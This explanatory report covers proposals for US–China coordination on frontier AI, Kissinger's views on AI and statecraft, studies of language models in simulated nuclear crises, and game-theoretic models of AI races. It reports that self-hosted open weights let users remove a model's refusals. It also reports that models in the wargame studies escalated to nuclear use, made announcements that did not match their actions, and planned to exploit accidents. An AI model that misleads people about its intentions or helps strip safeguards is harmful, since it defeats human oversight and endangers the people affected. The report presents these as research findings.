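# Proposals for great powers to coordinate on advanced AI

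## What does it mean for states to coordinate on advanced AI?

Coordination on advanced AI means that governments agree to inform, restrain or help one another over the most capable AI systems. Specialists call these systems frontier AI, a term that covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their expected successors. Most proposals centre on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. The two countries' leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Governments can bargain only over what they can count, guard or share, so what an agreement could contain depends largely on how companies make these models.

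### How a frontier model is made

AI models are trained and run on chips that do the same simple arithmetic many times in parallel. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. Compute is the computing power the chips supply. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's size is the total number of FLOPs it uses.

Chips are the easiest input to a model for a state to count or withhold, because they are physical objects, few firms can make the best ones, and the alternatives are much worse. According to the late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs two quadrillion operations a second at its fastest setting, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs fifty quadrillion when running a model. China has cheap electricity and generates about twice as much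 of it as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory remain the binding constraint.

Training has two main phases. During pre-training, software feeds the model a large part of the public internet and, after each wrong guess at what comes next, adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the next guess. During post-training, the model practises narrower tasks, such as fixing code, and the software reinforces whatever worked. A large run occupies a data centre for weeks or months, so a government might notice it, and lawmakers can write a rule based on the total number of calculations, measured in FLOP. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a rough convergence near 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by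 26 zeros) in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical framework and a draft bill in the US Congress.

It is unclear how much such a threshold would cover. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that leading Chinese models of 2025 used between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the threshold, and lists the figure for many leading American models as unknown. GCSP would pair the FLOP threshold with a capability test, which looks necessary given those numbers. Compute is also shifting from pre-training to post-training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects 55% for late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. A rule based on the size of a single pre-training run would miss most of that compute.

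Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without needing the data or the months of work, so the weights are what must be guarded. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models can't be recalled. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from a public website and running them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

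Deployment is the release of a model to users. A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. States could share the results of pre-release tests and reports of accidents after release. However, a rival with access can put millions of questions to a model and train another one on the answers, which the industry calls distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic disclosed in February that it had counted about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

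### Who would have to agree

The American and Chinese governments would be bargaining over models that companies build. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, they are technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). An agreement between the two governments has no effect on these companies until each government imposes it at home, and it might burden one country's companies more than the other's. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so a ban on publishing weights would probably hurt them more than their American competitors.

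Countries that supply or host the chips also matter to coordination. Firms in Taiwan fabricate the most advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese developers. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it lacks chips. If that is right, data centres in third countries already affect the pace of Chinese AI, and a limit that ignored them would be easy to evade.

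Other states have less leverage but have begun to act. GCSP lists new laws in Brazil and South Korea, guidance in India and the European Union, and a framework for frontier risks in the United Arab Emirates. In any arrangement, India and many poorer countries have a different concern: who gets to use the best models and on what terms. Xiao and colleagues deny that Chinese-American cooperation would amount to a "G2", a directorate of two powers, but say no framework can work without both countries.

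### How far China and open models trail

The size of the American lead over China in AI affects what either country would sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Most estimates put the current gap between American and Chinese models at half a year or somewhat more. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as an OpenAI model from the previous December. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months, plus perhaps another two because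 American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing them.

By late November the gap between American and Chinese models may have grown. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It expects Chinese models to lag by up to nine months. That figure is a projection based on tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation, but six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the current lag.

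There is contrary evidence in The Business Times. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below its American rivals on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles (81.1 against 83.4), down from a 15% gap earlier in the year. But a gap in scores doesn't measure how many months one model is behind another, and a test on which every strong model does well cannot distinguish between them. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on problems from a school mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 41.7% against 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another computer language. CAISI is part of the US government and outsiders cannot rerun its private test, but Epoch AI, which belongs to neither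 government, estimates a lag of about the same number of months.

Chinese developers hold this position with far less hardware. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, calculates that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap, though ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for this estimate is thin. If it is roughly right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so a pause would not simply use up a fixed American lead.

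Open-weight models are also close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranges for Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. By late November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also the leading open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore expect to download something comparable to today's best closed model in well under a year. An agreement between the US and China would prevent this only if it covered the publication of model weights.

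### The dangers

Proposals for coordination are meant to reduce two dangers. The first is harm that one state or group does to another using AI. GCSP lists cyberattacks on infrastructure and nuclear command systems, help for terrorists who want to design a pathogen, and persuasion on a larger scale than older propaganda reached. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. GCSP calls this the most disputed of its concerns and the hardest to define, although it too appears in national threat assessments.

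Much of the worry about loss of control concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human involvement. New systems might then arrive faster than people could test them, and the process might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more loosely, for AI in general. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions from the center's partnership with the company Scale AI. The best current models answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

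The two dangers affect bargaining differently. A government that fears attack wants to deny its rivals a capability that it would keep for itself. Nobody gains from loss of control, because the country that built the system is among the victims. Xiao and colleagues would therefore like the two powers to see each other as "co-risk bearers". They also describe how an accident could set off a conflict. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction abroad from a deliberate attack, and in a crisis it may assume the attack was deliberate.

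### From talking to joint control

Proposals differ most in how much sovereignty over its own laboratories a state gives up by joining.

Talking is the least demanding form of coordination. Officials compare fears and definitions without limiting what their governments can do. Much of this happens in "Track 2" meetings, where scholars and retired officers speak without binding their governments. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI since October 2019, and three of the resulting reports from each side deal only with terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

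To warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, states need an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to tell another quickly. Using this channel would mean giving up secrecy about their own failures. GCSP suggests a common definition of a reportable incident, which would include stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and significant loss of control. It also suggests a deadline of about 72 hours, much like the one New York's law sets for companies. States would be reporting to a rival, though, whereas companies in New York report to a government that isn't competing with them.

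Under common testing, states agree on which dangerous abilities to test for before a model's release and how to test for them, and they may share the results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an example among allies. In July, the British and American institutes jointly examined a Chinese model in the days before its developer planned to publish the weights. Letting a rival test one's own unreleased models would be much harder. Even the American government has so far asked American developers only for voluntary access, for up to 30 days before release, under a June 2026 executive order.

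Coordination becomes arms control when rival states agree to limits on making, holding or using a military capability. They might promise not to train a model with more than a given number of FLOP, or not to delegate research on new models to existing ones. Each state gives up some freedom to develop AI and relies on the other's promise to do the same.

Verified limits replace part of that trust with verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state would have to accept foreign inspectors, or instruments that foreigners trust, in data centres that may also serve its armed forces. Xiao and colleagues, writing about AI and nuclear weapons, list verification and the shortage of strategic trust among the obstacles even to dialogue.

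Joint control is the most extensive form of coordination, in which two or more states share authority over the training, custody or use of an AI system instead of each governing its own. Each state gives up sole command of what may be its most valuable military and economic asset, and in return gets a say over a system its rival would otherwise run alone.

The order is only rough. A country gives up nothing by accepting a limit far above anything it plans to build, but it could do itself great harm by honestly reporting that its weights were stolen. It is also unclear whether modest steps lead to larger ones. GCSP thinks they do, and cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where institutions grew out of narrow, practical measures. But governments in those fields could usually share safety information without giving a rival a military advantage, which is often not possible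 with frontier AI.

Deterrence by sabotage is the competing approach, and it requires no agreement or inspections. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, for instance by a cyberattack on the data centre, so they refrain from making one. A state still cannot safely run a project that its rivals find threatening, and it has no say in what they consider threatening.

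## How is AI thought to change statecraft and knowledge?

Every form of coordination, like deterrence by sabotage, depends on leaders who can judge what a rival intends. Henry Kissinger, who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, spent much of his last years warning that AI would weaken this ability. He made one claim about knowledge, that AI produces results without explaining them, and another about statecraft, that AI works at great speed, rivals can hide it, and private companies own it. The claim about knowledge is more serious, though it needs revising after eight years of progress in AI.

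### Results without explanation

Kissinger's 2018 essay for The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, starts from AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing innumerable games against itself. It then beat the world's best players with moves that no human had thought of. Kissinger doubted that such a machine could ever explain why its choices were the best ones. He compared AI with the printing press, which had let people test inherited beliefs against evidence. Civilisations have always had some way of explaining the world, he wrote, whether religion, reason, history or ideology, and AI might now surpass all of them. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, sums up the paradox that a technology that grew out of Enlightenment thought is displacing the philosophy behind it.

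In a 2023 essay about ChatGPT, Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher contrasted AI with Enlightenment knowledge, which grew in steps that people could test and teach. They wrote that AI systems instead start with an answer distilled from a huge store of text. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, quotes their view that AI has shaken human thinking more than anything since the invention of printing.

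Kissinger feared that people who get good answers without reasons would come to accept them, and then lose the capacity to think a problem through. A president who mobilises troops on a machine's advice may be unable to tell an ally why, or to notice when the advice has stopped being right. If the mobilisation goes wrong, it is hard to say who is responsible. The president will also find a rival's intentions harder to judge. Diplomats infer intentions partly by asking what they would do in the other side's place, which works badly if the other side is following a program's advice without understanding the reasons for it.

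*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, appeared in Foreign Affairs a year after Kissinger's death in November 2023. It is milder about AI as an adviser. As long as people remain the main actors, even with AI to inform and counsel them, the three expect shared norms to keep relations between states fairly stable. They are alarmed by AI that becomes a practically independent political and military force, which would replace the balance of power with an "uncharted disequilibrium". In a passage that Vandenbroeck reprints under the same title, they even suggest that AI could bring more objectivity, since it is "immune to fear and favor".

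Some of Kissinger's 2018 essay has aged badly. He wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", but his own example, AlphaGo, pursued only the goal its makers gave it, and later in the essay he complains that the machine has no purpose except winning. He also imagined a driverless car that, when challenged, could say only that it had been trained to act, not to explain. Today's language models, which answer in text, write long explanations of their decisions. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three of them played the leaders of nuclear powers and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in 21 games.

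It remains doubtful whether the models' written reasons produce their decisions. Payne found evidence both ways. Models that forecast well tended to do well, which suggests that the reasoning mattered. But one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, repeatedly described how its rival was exploiting its restraint and then carried on as before. So leaders now get plenty of reasons they can follow, but can't be sure that these reasons led to the decisions.

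An unexplained answer does little harm where people can check it some other way. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone knew how. AlphaGo's moves needed no explanation once it had won enough games. Foreign policy, the field Kissinger knew best, offers few such checks, so his claim about knowledge is strongest there. As Payne points out, the world has only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons and no case of their use in a crisis between great powers, so nobody can count how often nuclear advice turned out well.

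### Speed, secrecy and companies

The claim about speed is weaker. Kissinger expected AI to make larger mistakes than people do, and to make them faster. He thought the internet had already left political leaders without time to reflect. Bove (2023) reported in Fortune that Kissinger, then 99, wanted to warn the public about AI as he once had about nuclear weapons, but called AI a "totally new problem".

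However, a machine that analyses a crisis in seconds might give a president more time to think, since nobody is obliged to decide that quickly. Time runs short only if each side fears that the other will act at once on its own machine's advice. Governments can act to reduce that fear, which is about the rival's procedures. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would struggle to confirm those statements during a crisis, so some of the fear remains.

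One of the main points of *The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, is that countries and companies have no idea what the others are working on, according to Gizmodo. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* links the book to 1914, when, some historians say, uncertainty about the balance of power turned a minor event into a world war.

Much of frontier AI is visible to outsiders, since most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the American lead can be estimated fairly closely. Rivals can't see a company's finished but unreleased models, or what an army does with a model it has downloaded. But much of the uncertainty exists because developers themselves don't know how a model will act in untested circumstances, which is not a matter of secrecy. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 seemed peaceful until the scenario had a deadline. A government could share all its files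 on such a system and still not be able to tell its rival what the system would advise in a crisis. The comparison with 1914 fits this kind of uncertainty best. Payne, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, traces the miscalculations before the First World War to leaders who underestimated their opponents' determination.

Russia Matters reports that Schmidt listed centralised power among AI's significant risks in a November 2024 talk about *Genesis*, the book he had written with Kissinger and Mundie, and that he drew heavily on Cold War experience for his ideas about regulation. Smith, who reviewed the book for The Times of Israel's blogs, describes it as hopeful, though, and says it foresees unprecedented abundance. Kissinger had made a related complaint in 2018, when he wrote that scientists explore what is technically possible, the industry looks to its vast commercial prospects,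 and governments mostly ask what AI can do for security and intelligence.

The facts support this claim better than the one about speed. Companies own the frontier models and can refuse to let even the American government test them before release. During the Cold War, governments owned the bombs, so two leaders who made a deal controlled the weapons it covered. Companies still need government permission to buy chips and sell abroad, though, so officials probably have more authority over the firms than knowledge of the systems. Schmidt is not neutral on this, since he used to run Google. Gizmodo also notes that a report of his urged closer ties between the American military and private industry, which would make the government rely more on those companies.

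### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Kissinger's. It treats AI as a tool that makes one part of a decision cheaper. A Georgia Tech account of their work lists four parts: data about a situation, prediction (interpreting the data), judgement about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so people use more of it. They then also need more of what goes with it, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

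A bank that predicts which customers will repay a loan has records of millions of past loans and a clear goal, which is to get its money back. An army at war may lack good data, because the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods. It may also lack a clear goal, because ministers, generals and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy, and they doubt the popular picture of rapid robotic wars. In their abstract, quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they add that armies which adopt AI will tend to become more complex, and that data and judgement will become attractive targets. An earlier version, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), calls human judgement both a strength for an organisation and a strategic liability, presumably because an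 enemy who can confuse the people in charge does not need to defeat their machines.

The argument dates from before ChatGPT, and language models have blurred its central distinction. A user can ask a model what to do, and it will weigh the aims and recommend an option, which looks a lot like judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that someone still has to tell the model what counts as success, and that otherwise its recommendation depends on whatever its training and the wording of the question suggest. The crisis experiments support this answer, since small changes to a question can shift a model's choice from restraint to attack.

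Goldfarb and Lindsay say that judgement will be worth more, and Kissinger says that people will lose it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a skill can become scarcer and more valuable at the same time. Few sailors practise navigating by the stars because satellites normally work so well, but the skill matters most when an enemy jams a ship's satellite signal. If political judgement declines in the same way, a government may only discover the loss in an emergency.

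### Experts whom leaders cannot check

One objection to Kissinger is that leaders have always relied on experts they couldn't check, and this hasn't ruined statecraft. Few presidents could have verified a physicist's estimate of fallout or an intelligence analyst's reading of a photograph of a missile site. Kissinger himself admitted that he lacked technical competence in AI and learned about it from conversations that acquaintances helped him arrange.

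The best reply is that leaders check experts indirectly. A second physicist can find mistakes in the first one's estimate. A minister can ask for a second opinion from someone with different training and loyalties, and can dismiss an adviser who turns out to be wrong, which gives advisers a reason to be careful. Ministers also know roughly what makes people go wrong, such as ambition or loyalty to a department.

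A second copy of the same language model doesn't provide an independent opinion, though its answer may differ from the first. Jensen and colleagues put every question to eight models five times, and a model's five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation in a crisis. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Human advisers might be no more consistent, but nobody can run the same test on them because they would remember their earlier answers.

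In one respect, though, a model is easier to check than a human adviser. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of imaginary crises, changing one detail each time, which would be impractical with a person.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments from 2024 set the pattern for later studies. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a wargame. According to Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalations were sudden and unpredictable. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Payne adds that the models failed to respond meaningfully to differences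 between opponents. The models in both studies are long out of date, but Lamparth and colleagues included human players, unlike the larger studies of 2026.

Payne built a much longer game in which GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and the other had a bigger army. On each turn, a model assessed its situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more drastic one to represent an accident, and only that model's side knew it was an accident.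 Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. Threats rarely worked, since the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic action short of all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

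GPT-5.2 played more aggressively when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it held back and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The games are also relevant to Kissinger's worry about reading an adversary. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, it went further than announced in 70% of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. Just before one of GPT-5.2's late attacks, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted nothing worse than another threat.

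Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models planned to exploit their own. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. A human government could reason the same way. This is a problem for any channel for communicating about incidents, because the state that had the accident may prefer to leave its rival uncertain.

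The rules of Payne's game explain some of these results. After each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A player that held back while its opponent escalated was therefore bound to lose territory. This scoring largely predetermined GPT-5.2's defeats, which Payne treats as confirming the realist view that rivals exploit restraint. It also made concessions pointless, since a losing side that gave something up would only have lost faster. Real negotiators can sometimes trade a concession for an end to the crisis.

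Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a game against Beta. Launching destroys Beta and wins the game at no risk, and the instructions mention neither civilians nor morality. The test covered three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often, and its rate varied with the language. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to strike, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

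The language in which the model reasoned mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt for the situation in which Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. The rate was 37% when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese and 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. Advice that changes with the language the model reasons in is not objective, whatever the cause. Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary carries the memory of the atomic bombings. That is plausible, but Touchent couldn't inspect the training data, and no model mentioned Hiroshima.

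Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and at Scale AI ran the largest of these tests. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 questions by changing which real country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure or gave an official's opinion. Eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than prejudice, because some states do threaten early use. The results give no sign of a national style, since the two most escalatory models,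 GLM and DeepSeek, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, are all Chinese.

In another 25 scenarios, models had to decide whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM declined in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE cooperated in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most restrained models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate more often than five of the other seven. A model's caution in a crisis is therefore a poor guide to whether it would favour an agreement. The figures probably overstate the models' reluctance, because the models could only accept or refuse. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation, which is how governments usually approach arms control.

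GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies of 2026, and its behaviour depended almost entirely on the set-up.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision on behalf of a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest between two nuclear powers | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same contest, with defeat approaching | Every game |
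| Touchent | Last move of a game against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages count different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain such large differences. Someone might judge the model safe from the first row alone, but unfit for government use from the last.

### From simulated states to real governments

Experiments like these can show that a model's advice is unstable and which details change it. A defence ministry should want to know this before it buys a model. But the experiments can't show how often a government with AI advisers would go to war. A real recommendation passes through officials, officers and lawyers, any of whom may ignore it, and the leader who decides has to live with the consequences. Leaders also have choices that the tests leave out, and Jensen and colleagues mention several, such as signalling privately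 to the other side, consulting allies and requesting more information.

The models may also have treated the exercise as a game. Touchent deliberately presented it as one because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Models might also refuse in a real ministry, but the game format prevents the exercise from showing this. Payne raises the possibility that the models in Payne's study were echoing Cold War books in which strategists discuss tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

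It is hard to say when a model is too aggressive without people to compare it with. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts eight models through a dispute over Greenland and compares their actions with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But those governments faced different facts. Payne also warns of survivorship bias. Every great-power crisis on record ended without nuclear use, perhaps partly by luck, so the record may make human leaders look more restrained than they are.

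Kissinger's central claim is about how AI affects people, so a simulation in which models play every part cannot test it. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models make decisions together. To test Kissinger's claim, researchers would have to give officials a simulated crisis to manage, some with an AI adviser and some without, and make the adviser wrong some of the time. If officials with an adviser missed errors that the others caught, that would support Kissinger's fear that people stop thinking for themselves. If they caught the errors and used the rest of the advice well, Goldfarb and Lindsay's view would seem more plausible.

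## Why would rival powers race, and when would they rather coordinate?

Two well-advised governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation of this problem, known as the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to look after its own security, and many of the ways of doing so make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, Britain objected that it could only be meant for attack. AI can also be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds holes in American networks so that engineers can close them can also find holes in Chinese ones.

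The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't recognize it. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a guilty country would feel threatened by the NATO treaty. A government that reasons this way takes its rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake, which Britain made in the 1930s when it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany that was only insecure, but it helped lead to the war that devastated Europe.

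### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Two simple games show why some races are easier to avoid than others. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so no hunter has a reason to leave unless he thinks someone else will. But he can easily come to think so, because another hunter may not understand the plan or may distrust a third, and voicing the suspicion makes everyone more likely to leave. Game theorists also call this an assurance game, and some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma.

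In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whether or not the other cheats. In a single round both therefore cheat, although both would have preferred that neither did. Reassurance doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by cheating. To cooperate, the players need different payoffs, or repeated rounds in which each can punish the other for cheating.

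People can mistake a stag hunt for a game less favorable to cooperation if they overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't also leaves out the possibility that neither will.

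### A worked example

Which game the great powers are playing depends on payoffs and risks that nobody knows. The figures in this example are invented, only to show what the answer depends on. Two powers each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100, being dominated by the winner −50, and mutual restraint 40 to each. A catastrophe, such as loss of control, is worth −200 to each. If one or both powers race, the probability of catastrophe is p. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

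A power that races while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p) − 200p, or 100 − 300p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. At a 10% risk that is 70, well above the 40 from mutual restraint. Each power would therefore race if it expected the other to hold back, so mutual restraint is unstable. At a 20% risk, racing against a restrained rival yields 40, the same as mutual restraint. Above 20% it yields less, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

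| What one power can expect | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 70 | 10 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −42.5 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −65 | −95 |

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium when the risk of catastrophe is 30%, meaning that neither power can do better by changing course alone. A power that stops while its rival continues still faces the same risk and gives up its chance of winning. So a high risk makes mutual restraint possible but not certain. With the figures in the right-hand column, a power should hold back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will too.

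Restraint can also hold at a 10% risk if cheats are likely to get caught. Suppose a power that secretly breaks an agreement gets 70 if nobody notices. If the rival notices, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets 2.5. Cheating is worth less than restraint on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 44%, so a check that missed half of violations would be good enough. But this assumes the rival can catch up. If the cheat's head start let it win the resulting race 80% of the time, it would get 43 even when caught, so certain detection wouldn't deter it. Detecting cheating early, before the head start grows that large, may therefore matter more than detecting it often.

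The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a lone racer ran a 10% risk but a race between two carried a risk above 40%, a mutual race would be the worst outcome for both. The game would then be Chicken, in which each side tries to frighten the other into backing down. Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation among the usual tactics. A government's public indifference to the dangers of AI is therefore weak evidence of what it believes in private.

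### When competitors skimp on safety

In practice, the risk depends on how careful competitors choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability level and chooses a level of precaution, which slows it down. The team with the highest ability minus precaution finishes first, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI works safely. All the teams share one level of enmity, which is how much each minds losing to another. At full enmity, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

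Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and the range of possible abilities is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own ability, and 42% if both know both, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the 42% to 23%. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams at full enmity, it is 60% even when no team knows anyone's ability.

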